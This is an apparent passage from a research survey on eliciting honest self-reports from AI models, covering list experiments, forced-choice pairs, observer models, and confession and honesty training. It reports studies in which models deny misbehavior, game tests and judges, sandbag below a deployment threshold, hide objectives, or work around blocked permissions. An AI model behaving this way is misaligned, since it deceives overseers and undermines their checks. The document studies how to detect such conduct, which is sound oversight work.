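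A model could also randomize its answer without a coin by giving the word "yes" exactly the right probability. Jang and colleagues found that models are very bad at this. When they told GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it chose A in all 200 calls. In simulated coin tosses, it output heads 85% of the time. Warnings about the bias and step-by-step instructions did not fix this, although the model could accurately describe the target distribution.

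Errors of this size would ruin the estimates. Suppose a model answers in the forced-response design, where heads always means "yes". Its true answer is "no", and its coin lands heads 85% of the time. A researcher who assumes a fair coin would calculate

$$\frac{0.85 - 0.5}{0.5} = 0.70$$

and report that the model admitted the behavior at a rate of 70%. In Warner's design with a probability of 0.7, a model that always selected the more likely statement and denied it would never say "yes". The estimate would be (0 − 0.3) / 0.4, or −75%, which is impossible.

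Measuring the bias in a model's coin tosses and correcting for it may not be enough. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several newer models toss a nearly fair coin in one language and a badly biased one in another. Most of the models were much better at inventing random four-digit PINs, so a researcher could have the model write a PIN and count anything below 5000 as heads, but the PIN would still be in the text for the researcher to read. Software could instead toss the coin, show the model the result and delete the record, but the model could not verify the deletion.

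Current models can easily count a list of five items. In *The Position Curse* (2026), Qwen3.5 models with at least 4 billion weights gave the length of sequences of up to 20 items with at least 94% accuracy. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that one leading model could count up to 89 letters separated by commas, but only 19 when a different symbol separated them.

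These tests only required the model to count items. In a list experiment, the model reports how many statements it agrees with, so it has to judge each one and add up the results. A reasoning model will probably write out those judgments first, including whether it agrees that torture can be justified. It has then answered the direct question, and anyone who can read the reasoning can see the answer. This might be why GPT-5, a reasoning model, gave matching results in all of Chupilkin's formats, though Chupilkin did not test that explanation. A model that does not write out its judgments keeps them hidden but is more likely to miscount. Researchers can measure how often it miscounts by using lists of plain facts.

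Few people who answer a list experiment have heard of the method, but a language model's training data probably describes it, including the finding that sensitive items raise the count. The model may therefore give a higher count because that is the expected result, or it may recognize the purpose of the question and answer more guardedly.

Bose tested whether naming a classic experiment in the prompt changes how a model behaves in it. In Asch's conformity experiment, several people working for the experimenter give the same wrong answer to an easy question about line lengths, and about a third of the real participants go along with them. Bose gave three open models a text version. When the prompt presented it as a routine group task, gpt-oss-120B never conformed. When the prompt named the Asch experiment, it conformed 83.3% of the time, and it sometimes gave the correct answer in its explanation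 before overriding it. With unfamiliar symbols in place of the lines, it conformed 39.2% of the time. The two Llama models stayed near zero either way.

Naming the experiment made gpt-oss-120B much more sensitive to whether the prompt described outcomes as gains or losses, but it never produced a sunk cost effect, the tendency to continue a failing project because of money already spent. The name is also a hint, since a model told that a study is about conformity may take this as an instruction to conform.

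Bose did not test whether models recognize an experiment when the prompt doesn't name it. The unnamed textbook version of the line task produced no conformity, so familiar material alone did not change the behavior. That is mildly reassuring for list experiments, which researchers don't normally identify to respondents. But models might still recognize one from its unusual request to say how many items apply and not which, since GPT-4 and other models recognized a personality survey from five items. A researcher could run the list with the name "list experiment", with a false name, and with no name to see whether the counts change.

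### A list experiment on a safety constraint

A better test would use a statement the researcher can check, such as "My actions here can reach outside systems." The researcher would run many copies of a session with a coding agent. In a random half, software would open a connection to an outside server the researcher owns, and in the other half it would block all outside connections. The agent would then report how many statements on a list were true.

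The harmless statements should be facts about the session that vary from run to run:

- The project folder contains more than ten files.
- The task description mentions a deadline.
- The newest file is written in Python.
- The computer's clock shows a time after noon.

Software would make each of the first four statements true in half of the runs, independently of the others and of the connection. It would then delete those settings, because anyone who kept them could work out the answer to the fifth statement from the count. If the agent had a 50% chance of counting the fifth statement, a total of three would raise the probability that it did so to only 60%, whereas in Chupilkin's design a total of three revealed the answer. A total of five would still reveal it, but would occur in only one in sixteen of the runs in which the agent counted the fifth statement.

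The results should show whether the answers change with the connection, not just whether the agent admits more. In this invented example, the short list averages 2.0 in both settings:

| Method | Says it can reach outside, connection open | Says it can reach outside, connection blocked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| List experiment (long-list averages 2.9 and 2.6) | 90% | 60% | 30 points |

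The list more than doubles the agent's admissions when the connection is open, but it also produces many more false admissions when the connection is blocked. The answers separate the two settings no better than answers to the direct question do. With 1,000 runs of the long list in each setting, the difference between settings would have a standard error of about 5 points, compared with about 2 for the direct question.

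The placebo should be another uncertain fact about the agent's surroundings that the agent could check just as easily but has no reason to deny. One example is "This computer has more than eight processor cores," if software varied the number of cores. The list and the direct question should give the same results for this statement. If the list also raised the number of agents claiming more than eight cores, its effect on the outside-systems statement would not be evidence of concealment. A plainly false statement can still serve as a separate check on the effect of list length.

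The agent also needs something to hide. In half of the runs, it would read the actual network setting shortly before the question. In half of those, the instructions would add that any session with outside access must stop until a person approves it, which gives an agent trying to finish its task a reason to deny the connection. An agent that has read "open" and then says it cannot reach outside is misreporting a fact it was just given. If the list corrected that answer, the concealment it offers would have worked. If it didn't, the method would be at fault, since the agent had the information. Neither method should help in the runs where the agent never saw the setting or any other clue to it.

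The researcher should use many versions of the list, with different harmless statements and wordings, because repeated runs of one prompt may mostly give the same answer. Jang and colleagues found that changing the order of options and the phrasing of questions reduced the error in simulated survey answers by 21%. The researcher should also save any reasoning the agent writes and separately analyze the runs in which it judges the statements one by one.

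The easiest first step is to ask the direct question in runs where the agent has read the setting and has a reason to deny it. If nearly all the answers are correct, there is no denial for a list experiment to remove, and the researcher can skip the rest of the experiment.

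## Third-person and forced-choice questions tried on models

Researchers use list experiments to try to get past a model's flat denials by hiding its answer. A simpler method is to change the question, either by asking about someone else, as Fisher did with people, or by using a format in which the model can't deny everything.

### "You" compared with AI agents in general

Blandfort and Pawar found a 15-point gap between models' answers about "you" and about AI agents in general, averaged over the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehavior (95% confidence interval 11 to 19). The gap was 9 points when the models could see the exact test items.

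The models did not simply give lower numbers for themselves. On exam accuracy, where a high number is flattering, they rated themselves 7 points above agents in general. For misbehavior, the average errors in the predicted rates were:

| Behavior | Question about "you" (points) | Question about AI agents (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Using forbidden tools | −42 | −35 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 |
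| Blackmail and similar conduct | −33 | −17 |
| Breaking airline policy | −12 | −5 |
| Giving in to a user who objects | −8 | +5 |
| Choosing wrong exam answers for points | −2 | +31 |

The last row shows that a less flattering answer can be less accurate. On average, the models were nearly right about how often they would choose wrong answers for points, but their estimates for AI agents were far too high. Across all nine evaluations, asking about agents reduced the average bias from −19 points to −7, but the average error, ignoring direction, rose slightly from 25 points to 27. Much of the improvement in bias came from overestimates canceling out underestimates.

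Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Flash gave lower estimates of misconduct when the question named it. Llama 4 Maverick gave 14 different estimates of how often it would choose exam answers for points, but only two once the description made clear that those answers were wrong. For forbidden tools, five of the six smaller models predicted exactly 0% in every condition, even when a fuller description explained how the pressure on the agent would build up.

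In the final test, the models' estimates for this behavior were 2 points too low when they had only the vague description and 21 points too low when they saw the exact items. Some of these models may have misunderstood the vaguer question, since choosing the answer worth the most points sounds like good exam technique, but the larger error suggests that their lower estimates were denials rather than corrections. Developers therefore face a trade-off, because a vague question leaves them unsure which behavior the model is admitting to, and an explicit one makes an admission less likely.

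### Changing only the subject of the question

The original questions differed in more than their subject. The one about AI agents had its own introduction and asked about 100 agents, which may have encouraged the model to estimate a number. Both questions also described the situation as happening to "you", so a model asked about agents might still have imagined itself. Blandfort and Pawar separated these effects by rewording the questions for their six smaller models:

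| Description of the situation | Final question | Answers of exactly 0 | Correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| About "you" | About "you" | 72% | +0.11 |
| About "you" | About AI in general | 49% | +0.19 |
| About an AI assistant | About "you" | 75% | +0.07 |
| About an AI assistant | About AI in general | 54% | +0.06 |

The share of zeros depends almost entirely on the final question. A third-person description makes little difference if the question still ends with "would you?" This may be why third-person phrasing did not reduce denials in the researchers' other tests.

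According to Blandfort and Pawar, a model asked "would you?" tends to state a policy, such as "I would not", which becomes a prediction of zero. Asked about a typical assistant, the same model estimates a frequency. It may reason that assistants trained on human feedback tend to defer to a confident user, and answer 100. Both answers could be sincere, just as a nurse might say "I wash my hands before seeing each patient" and also estimate that nurses in general forget one time in ten.

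Asking about AI in general raised the correlation from +0.11 to +0.19, possibly because it produced fewer zeros. But the improvement disappeared when the description was also in the third person. When the exact items were shown, the correlation was between +0.32 and +0.38 for every version.

The reworded questions also allow a direct test for self-knowledge. If a model knew that it gave in to users more often than other models on law questions, its estimate for itself should exceed its estimate for AI in general by more on law than on other subjects. Write $\hat{y}$ for a predicted rate, $y$ for a measured rate and $i$ for the condition. The test is the correlation

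$$\mathrm{corr}\left(\hat{y}_i^{\,\text{you}} - \hat{y}_i^{\,\text{general}},\; y_i - \bar{y}_i^{\,\text{others}}\right)$$

where $\bar{y}_i^{\,\text{others}}$ is the average measured rate of the other models. In four versions of the test, the correlation ranged from −0.03 to +0.05, and none of the results was distinguishable from zero.

Asking a model about AI in general can produce less biased answers than asking it about itself, without revealing anything more about that model. Suppose one coding agent works around a blocked permission in 5% of sessions and another does so in 60%, and both estimate that a typical agent would do it in 30%. Compared with each agent's own rate, the first estimate is 25 points too high and the second is 30 points too low. The average bias is close to zero, but the estimates don't help a programmer tell which agent is safer.

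A developer also cannot correct a self-report by adding 15 points, because models' answers about themselves and about AI in general correlated at only +0.23 for giving in to a user and +0.03 for forbidden tools on individual test items. The two questions produce different rankings that happen to be about equally accurate.

Asking about a model by name did not help either. Each of the six smaller models answered questions about all six, including itself. When asked about forbidden tools, they gave the same denial for every model, so the denial is not specific to questions that say "you". For exam accuracy, their predictions were no better for themselves (an average correlation of +0.16) than for the others (+0.15).

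### Simulated survey respondents

Third-person wording has had some success when models simulate respondents in opinion surveys. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, had Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4.1-mini simulate 5,441 American respondents, using profiles that gave each person's age, race, party and five other characteristics. The models answered ten questions from a 2020 election survey, and the researchers compared their answers with those of real respondents.

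On nine of the questions, the researchers judged one answer more socially acceptable than the others. All three models leaned toward that answer more than people did. The average gap was 0.22 for the smaller Llama, 0.12 for the larger one and 0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible gap.

The researchers then reworded the questions in the third person, for example by asking how "this respondent" would assess government spending on health insurance. They also removed loaded words and relabeled some answer options. The average distance from the human answers, in either direction, fell from 0.31 to 0.25 for the smaller Llama and from 0.20 to 0.15 for GPT-4.1-mini, but rose from 0.18 to 0.22 for the larger Llama. Only the change in the smaller Llama was consistent enough across questions to suggest that it would hold for other questions. When the researchers changed only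 the grammatical person, the distance fell reliably for both the smaller Llama and GPT-4.1-mini.

Their other changes were less useful. Reversing the direction of a question sometimes altered its meaning, and an instruction to reason logically had mixed effects. Promising that nobody would judge the answers moved GPT-4.1-mini 0.065 further from the human results. Promising anonymity had not helped in Blandfort and Pawar's tests either.

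Simulating people differs from self-report. A model can learn how Americans answer political questions from text about Americans, and the researcher wants to know how a particular respondent would answer, so a third-person question fits the task. In a self-report, switching to the third person changes the subject from the model to someone else. Chapala and colleagues also wanted answers that matched those of a population, whereas a self-report has to match the individual model. Moving it closer to the average assistant makes it less accurate if the model is unusual.

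### Pairs of equally desirable statements

A forced-choice question prevents a model from claiming every virtue. *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement* (Li, Shi and colleagues) compared forced choice with ordinary rating scales on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) went further by matching the statements in each pair for desirability and checking the results against known personality profiles.

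The researchers started with 98 statements from a public questionnaire on the Big Five traits. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how desirable each statement would be for an adult, from 1 to 9. An optimization program then chose 30 pairs in which the two statements concerned different traits but had nearly equal ratings. The largest difference within a pair was 0.18. One pair was "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure", both rated 9.00. Another was "Cut others to pieces" (1.00) and "Dislike myself" (1.02).

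Next, the researchers created 50 fictional personas with known scores on the five traits and described each in plain language. Nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families played every persona. Each model completed the questionnaire in two formats. In one, it rated the 60 statements separately from 1 to 7. In the other, it marked on a seven-point scale which statement in each pair described it better and by how much. It completed each format twice, once told to be as honest as possible and once told to make a really good impression.

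A statistical model converted the answers into trait scores. For each trait, the researchers subtracted a persona's score under the honest instruction from its score under the good-impression instruction and calculated

$$d = \frac{\text{average difference across personas}}{\text{standard deviation of the differences}}$$

They reversed the sign for neuroticism, so that a positive $d$ always means a shift toward the more desirable answer. If a model raised agreeableness by 0.6 on average and the differences had a standard deviation of 0.5, $d$ would be 1.2.

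With separate ratings, scores shifted in the desirable direction for all five traits in all nine models. Most models had an average shift above 0.5, the level at which Okada and colleagues advise against using a questionnaire. With matched pairs, the shift fell sharply for every model, typically to below 0.5, and was often close to zero for individual traits. Some models' scores still shifted noticeably in the desirable direction.

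The pairs were often worse at recovering the known profiles. For most models, the correlation between the true and estimated scores stayed above 0.50, but at 0.50 the estimates account for only a quarter of the variation in the true scores. Part of the loss may come from having 30 answers instead of 60. The researchers made this comparison under the honest instruction, so it doesn't show which format recovers a profile better when the model is trying to look good.

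Noise could also make the pairs look more resistant to faking than they are. If the average difference stayed at 0.6 but less precise scores doubled the standard deviation from 0.5 to 1.0, $d$ would fall from 1.2 to 0.6 even though the model faked just as much. Noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the honest and good-impression profiles of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also closer together before the researchers divided by the standard deviation.

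Matched pairs also reveal little about the level of a trait, in models as in people. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be how well two equally desirable statements describe a respondent, and suppose the respondent exaggerates both by the same amount $b$. The choice depends on the difference:

$$(u_1 + b) - (u_2 + b) = u_1 - u_2$$

If a respondent exaggerates equally on both statements in a pair, the exaggeration cancels out, but so would a real improvement of the same size in both. A model that training had made equally worse in every respect could therefore give the same answers as before. Pairing good statements with bad ones would reveal such changes, but a respondent could then simply choose the good ones. In simulations, *Why Forced-Choice and Likert Items Provide the Same Information on Personality* found that long questionnaires with such mixed pairs captured the same information as rating scales,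 including the tendency to give socially desirable answers.

The models in this study were also following instructions, so the results show how far a model can improve a persona's image when told to. That may differ from how much it flatters itself unprompted.

### Choosing between two situations

Blandfort and Pawar used a different kind of forced choice, *paired comparison*, which describes two situations and asks in which one the model would be more likely to take a certain action, such as using a forbidden tool. The model can't answer "neither", and many such choices produce a ranking of situations. These rankings had an average correlation of +0.22 with the models' behavior, compared with +0.04 for direct questions. Paired comparison did not cover demographic bias, where direct questions did worst, but leaving that evaluation out raises the average for direct questions only to about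 +0.06.

The improvement was large where models had flatly denied misbehavior. For forbidden tools, the correlation rose from 0.00 to +0.21. But the rankings fit other models' behavior about as well as the model's own, so they probably reflect general knowledge of which situations lead AI agents to misbehave. When models saw the exact items, paired comparison did no better overall than asking for a rate (+0.22 against +0.24). A ranking could also help a programmer decide which situations to test first, but it doesn't show how often the agent misbehaves in any of them, so it can't establish whether the agent is safe.

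Paired comparison worked better when the larger models could reason before answering:

| Model | Without reasoning | With a little reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.26 | +0.42 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.12 | +0.39 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +0.01 | +0.45 |

One possible reason is that models answering without reasoning sometimes choose an answer by its letter rather than its content. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave nine models 18 dilemmas, each with two options labeled A and B, and swapped the labels in half of the runs. In one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 40 runs, 20 with each labeling. Averaging these runs makes the model look evenly divided between the options, even though its answers showed no sign that it had weighed them.

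When the researchers used Opus 4.8 through Anthropic's subscription software, it mostly gave the same letter in both orders for 61% of the dilemmas. That share was 22% when they used it directly with reasoning turned on. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the share fell from 100% to 22%. Random choices would match in about 34% of dilemmas, so Claude Sonnet 5's 50% without reasoning could be chance. Won and colleagues did not test paired comparisons of situations, but a similar habit of favoring one letter would pull those rankings toward ties and weaken their correlation with behavior.

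Evidence on forced choice in general is mixed. *GYROval* (2026) cites research in which models' survey answers looked almost random once corrected for the order and labels of the options, and other research in which answers were fairly consistent across multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Okada and colleagues' results can't be due to letter choices alone, because a model that ignored the statements could not have recovered the personas' profiles. Researchers using a new set of pairs should compare each item's answers in the two orders before averaging them.

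### A pair about oversight

A forced-choice question for the programmer's overnight coding agent might ask which of these statements describes it better:

- "When a permission blocks my task, I ask before trying another route."
- "When I take a shortcut, I mention it in my final report."

Both describe an agent that cooperates with human oversight, and researchers can check both. They could run the agent in sessions that block a permission it needs and offer it a tempting shortcut, then count how often it asks and how often it reports. In this invented example, three agents all give an accurate answer:

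| Agent | Asks before trying another route | Reports its shortcuts | Accurate choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 95% | Reporting |
| Uneven | 30% | 80% | Reporting |
| Reckless | 5% | 20% | Reporting |

The programmer learns that asking is each agent's weaker habit, which might be a reason to block risky commands outright rather than rely on the agent to ask. But the answer does not distinguish the careful agent from the reckless one. Researchers should also ask which statement better describes a typical coding agent. If every model gives the same answer to that question, the choice may reveal nothing specific to the model being tested.

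The pair works only if both statements are equally attractive. Suppose the uneven agent's honest ratings would be 3 out of 7 for asking and 5 for reporting. If it exaggerates both by 2 points, the ratings become 5 and 7, and it still chooses reporting. If asking sounds much more virtuous and the agent adds 4 points to it but only 1 to reporting, the ratings become 7 and 6, and it wrongly chooses asking.

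A second pair can help detect this problem by describing the same habits as faults: "I sometimes try another route without asking" and "I sometimes leave shortcuts out of my report." An agent that chose reporting as its better habit should choose not asking as its worse fault. If it doesn't, at least one of the pairs is probably badly matched.

Someone has to judge whether the statements sound equally good. Okada and colleagues used two of the models they were testing, and those models' ratings of 100 personality adjectives had a correlation of 0.95 with people's ratings. Even so, individual ratings can be well off. If people's ratings had a standard deviation of 2.5 points on the nine-point scale, the typical error in predicting them from the models' ratings would be

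$$2.5 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.95^2} \approx 0.8 \text{ points}$$

which is more than four times the largest difference that the researchers allowed within a pair.

What is desirable in an adult is also the wrong standard for an AI agent. "I work well without supervision" describes a good quality in an employee but could be worrying in a coding agent. *Spotting the "Ideal" Personality Response*, a study of forced-choice tests for job applicants, suggests that desirability depends on the job even for people. Developers' safety staff might prefer an agent that asks before acting, while programmers who don't want to be interrupted overnight might prefer one that reports afterwards. Hommel (2023) notes that there are no consistent guidelines on how many judges should rate desirability or who they should be.

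The two statements in a pair should, above all, sound equally good to the model answering the question, since its own sense of what sounds good could bias its choice. Researchers can test this with the good-impression instruction, telling the model to present itself in the best possible light and having it answer the pair many times in both orders. The pair passes if the model chooses each statement about half the time in each order. If it chooses the statement about asking in 90% of runs, the pair is badly matched for that model, whatever other judges think.

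The test would have to use the same conversation as the real question. If a programmer has just written "Please don't wake me tonight", asking sounds less desirable, and a pair of options that was evenly matched before that message may no longer be.

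## Models trained to report on themselves

Instead of rewording the questions, a developer can train the model to report on itself by comparing its self-reports with its behavior and rewarding the ones that match. The bogus pipeline made people more candid by convincing them that a machine could expose a lie. With a model, the check can be real, so the trainer doesn't have to deceive anyone. A real check also penalizes false admissions, which the bogus pipeline may encourage.

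### An observer that shares the model's weights

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), a project with the research organization Transluce, applies this idea to Qwen3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model. The researchers gave the model a new role, the *observer*, alongside its usual role as the assistant. The observer answers questions about the assistant in the third person. It runs on the same weights, so it has access to whatever the assistant computes while reading a conversation. The assistant never sees these questions or answers, so they can't influence what it does next.

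In one example, the assistant falsely claimed to have executed code and repeated the claim when the user asked about it. The observer identified the claim as false. The researchers separated the roles so that they could reward the observer for accuracy alone, without the pressure to please users that shapes the assistant.

In the first of two training stages, the observer learned to imitate about 45,000 example answers. Half were predictions of how the assistant would respond to a user request. The researchers sampled five responses to each request, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote questions whose answers fit at least four of the five. The observer saw only the request and had to say, for instance, how the response would begin. For the other half, the researchers told the assistant to adopt one of 500 traits, such as speaking like a pirate. The observer saw the response but not the instruction,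 and had to explain the assistant's behavior.

In the second stage, the observer reasoned before answering and received a reward for accuracy. Some questions were multiple choice, with wrong options that described how four other models had responded to the same request. A description that would fit any assistant was therefore not enough. Other questions asked how often the assistant would show some behavior if a specific part of the prompt changed. If the observer predicted a rate $p$ and the measured rate was $y$, its reward was

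$$1 - (p - y)^2$$

With a measured rate of 20%, a prediction of 30% would earn 0.99 and a prediction of 90% only 0.51.

The researchers then tested the observer on five kinds of misbehavior that had not appeared in its training. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case of misbehavior gets a higher suspicion score $s$ than a randomly chosen case without it, with ties counting as half:

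$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{bad}} > s_{\text{good}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{bad}} = s_{\text{good}})$$

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. If two bad transcripts scored 0.9 and 0.4 and two good ones scored 0.5 and 0.1, the bad transcript would score higher in three of the four possible pairs of one bad and one good transcript, so the AUROC would be 0.75.

| What the observer had to detect | Cases | AUROC |
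|---|---|---|
| Changing an ethical judgment to match the user's opinion | 1,500 | 0.863 |
| Changing the answer to a science question because the user mentioned a harmful purpose | 146 | 0.814 |
| Proposing a command that games a software test | 40 | 0.985 |
| Falsely claiming to have run code or to be human | 400 | 0.984 |
| Letting irrelevant stakes shift a numerical estimate | 262 | 0.890 |

One question about irrelevant stakes was how many black spots there are on all living giraffes. The observer had to predict whether the assistant's estimates would change if a high number meant a donation to a bad cause.

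The observer had the highest average of the methods compared:

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same kind of training, in the assistant's own role | 0.877 |
| General honesty training | 0.864 |
| Outside model reading the transcript (GLM-5.3) | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Plain follow-up question to the untrained assistant | 0.776 |

An *activation oracle* is a separately trained model that receives the assistant's internal activity and answers questions about it in words. On a different test, predicting features of a response before the assistant wrote it, the oracle was correct 71% of the time, compared with 63% for the observer.

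The separate observer role did modestly better than the assistant's own role, but the two versions were trained differently. The observer got brief extra practice with the answer format used in scoring, and its second training stage included the multiple-choice questions, unlike the other version's.

The 0.907 also comes from the probabilities the model assigned to each possible answer, which a user wouldn't normally see. When the observer reasoned and then stated a percentage, its average score was 0.823, about the same as GLM-5.3's 0.822. The second stage of training had raised the observer's score on these stated percentages from 0.719, but it added almost nothing to the 0.907, since the first stage alone reached about 0.90.

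AUROC also doesn't account for how rare the misbehavior is. While building the science test, the researchers found 73 cases where the assistant lied and 3,983 where it didn't, then kept 73 of each. A detector with an AUROC of 0.81 might catch 74% of the lies and wrongly flag 26% of the honest answers. On the full set, it would flag 54 lies and about 1,036 honest answers, so only one flag in twenty would be correct.

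Training the observer also made plain follow-up questions to the assistant more effective, raising their score from 0.776 to 0.892. The assistant may have become better at reporting on itself, or its behavior may have changed in ways that made misconduct easier to spot. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations, but GLM-5.3's score rose only from 0.828 to 0.848, which suggests that the transcripts had not become much more revealing.

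### Whether sharing weights gives inside knowledge

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* tests whether the observer benefits from access to the assistant's own computation. The researchers trained two larger outside models, Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super, on the same data about Qwen. These models averaged 0.684 and 0.647, lower than the observer's average, and the paper presents this gap as evidence that the access helps.

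The gap probably exaggerates the benefit. GLM-5.3 had no access to Qwen's computation and no special training, yet it averaged 0.828. On false claims of running code or being human, it scored 0.995, while the trained outside models scored between 0.52 and 0.63 in the detailed results. Detecting those claims requires no inside knowledge, because a chatbot without tools can't have run code. Something about the training or the scoring must have made the outside models worse at an easy task.

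The ethical dilemmas are better evidence. The transcript often contains little more than a verdict, so an outside reader has few clues to whether the user's opinion changed it. GLM-5.3 scored 0.697 on a sample of 400 dilemmas, well below the observer's 0.863 on the full set. The observer can use the same weights that would have produced the verdict if the user had given no opinion. That would give it knowledge an outside reader lacks, but this knowledge may come from working out what the assistant would otherwise have answered rather than from any record of why it answered as it did.

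*Looking Inward*, a 2024 study of self-prediction, found that on simpler tasks models predicted their own answers better than other models did. After training on 30,000 examples, Llama 3.1 70B correctly predicted details of its answers, such as the second character, 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, was right 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own answers better than Llama predicted them (49.4% against 36.6%), so the advantage was not simply due to one model being stronger.

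The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its predictions matched its new behavior (35.4%) better than its old behavior (21.7%), even though the new training included no predictions. But models failed to predict properties of longer responses, such as the sentiment of a movie review. They also were no better than another model at predicting whether they would give in to a user. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time, although GPT-4o had a different task because it judged a response that Llama had already given.

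Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, reached a more skeptical conclusion. They trained open models from three families to answer questions about their own behavior, mostly about how an edit to a prompt would affect their answers. The training improved accuracy, including on some kinds of question it had left out. But when they tested whether the gains were specific to the model making the predictions, they found no consistent sign of privileged access.

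Zeng and colleagues measure *skill*, which is how much a model's predictions improve on a simple rule that ignores the particular example. A model whose answer changes after 5% of edits can be right 95% of the time by always predicting "no change", but its skill would be zero. Strong models still make plain errors when predicting whether an edit will change their answers. In one case, adding a misleading sentence to a grade-school math problem changed the answers of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 623 to 622 in at least nine of ten trials, though both models had predicted that it would make no difference.

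### Single responses and general habits

Blandfort and Pawar tested whether training for single responses also teaches a model about its habits. They trained four models in the manner of *Looking Inward*, then asked them to describe their behavior in the evaluations used in the rest of their study:

| Model | Single responses predicted correctly | Correlation of self-reported habits with behavior |
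|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | +0.18 → +0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | +0.13 → +0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | +0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | +0.02 → +0.04 |

Always guessing the most common answer would have correctly predicted 38% to 43% of the single responses. All four models ended well above that, but their descriptions of their habits hardly improved.

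Blandfort and Pawar also tried teaching habits directly. They showed a model several example questions and trained it to state how many times out of 100 it would answer "yes" to questions like those. They tested the training on a tendency that varies widely between models, which is how much more often a model claims a behavior when claiming it means saying "yes" than when it means saying "no". On new subjects, the correlation between a model's predictions and its own tendency rose from 0.46 to 0.93 for Llama and from −0.17 to 0.72 for DeepSeek.

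Training the models to describe a tendency changed the tendency itself, by about 27 percentage points on average in Llama and 5 in Gemma. After training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions about itself fit its old behavior (0.95) better than its new behavior (0.85), so it was partly describing the model it had been before. A developer could measure the new behavior and retrain the model on it, but that might change the behavior again.

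The observer's training had a similar effect, even though the researchers interleaved it with training meant to keep the assistant's behavior steady. When they sampled new responses from the assistant afterwards, only 70% of the predictions used in the first stage still applied. Some would have failed on new responses from the original assistant too, but the responses had also become shorter, so the training accounted for part of the change.

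Training models to report on one habit rarely improved their reports on others. After training, Gemma's self-reports about demographic bias went from no correlation with its behavior to a correlation of +0.41. Part of that gain came from its behavior becoming more typical, and so easier to predict from other models' behavior. Subtracting that effect left an improvement of 0.29. Training did not consistently improve self-reports about exam accuracy or giving in to users, and models mostly still denied that they would use forbidden tools.

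Blandfort and Pawar offer a tentative explanation for why a model trained to report how often it gives in to users knows this only for the subjects covered in training. When a model reads a prompt, it computes something close to its response, and training can teach it to report a property of that computation. But the rate at which it gives in across many conversations is not part of any one computation, so training can only teach it that rate as a fact to memorize.

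### Confessions and false confessions

Some training is meant to make models more willing to report what they already know. In December 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI introduced *confessions*, reports that a model writes after finishing a task. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model lists what a good answer should have done, assesses whether its own answer did so, and notes any uncertainties. A judge model rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer.

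Barak and colleagues accept that the judge can make mistakes. They argue that training will still favor honesty as long as it is the easier way to earn the reward. For example, if the judge would accept a false denial half the time but an honest admission 80% of the time, training favors the admission. Admissions should be easy to verify, because the model can point to the exact fault for the judge to check.

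In one test, a model wrote letters whose sentences had to alternate between 12 and 18 words. The judge of the letters was bad at counting, and the model learned to fool it by writing "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. During training, the judge missed more of these failures. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

In a later analysis, Barak and colleagues looked at several kinds of misbehavior that the training had not covered, and compared the model's confessions before and after training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say that it had failed an objective as a result, and less likely to say only that it was unsure. When it hadn't misbehaved, training changed little. Results got worse on one test, in which the model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. It often admitted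 that it had given wrong answers, but not that it had done so to stay below the limit.

The check on confessions is less direct than the check on the observer, because the judge has to assess the confession from the transcript, without independent information about what happened. Barak and colleagues also found that confessions fail more often when the model was confused than when it misbehaved knowingly. This matters for safety constraints because a model that mistakes the real internet for a simulation, as Mythos 5 apparently did for most of its run, has no knowing misbehavior to confess.

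Honesty training can be very effective when a model knows something and withholds it. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li et al. (2026) questioned models about hidden objectives. Before this training, the models lied, and interrogation detected none of the objectives. After it, detection reached an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Chaurasia, Tan and Li describe the training examples in *off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*. The model answers a factual question, falsely half the time, and then truthfully says whether it lied. So practice at admitting factual lies carried over to admitting hidden objectives. The training also led the models to make more factual mistakes on similar questions.

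General honesty training also nearly matched the observer. Its average rose from 0.864 to 0.884 when the researchers added a prompt asking for complete honesty. The observer's remaining lead came from the test of irrelevant stakes, where it scored 0.890 against 0.767. That test requires the model to predict how its estimates would shift, so willingness to tell the truth is not enough. On the other four tests, the two methods averaged about 0.91 each.

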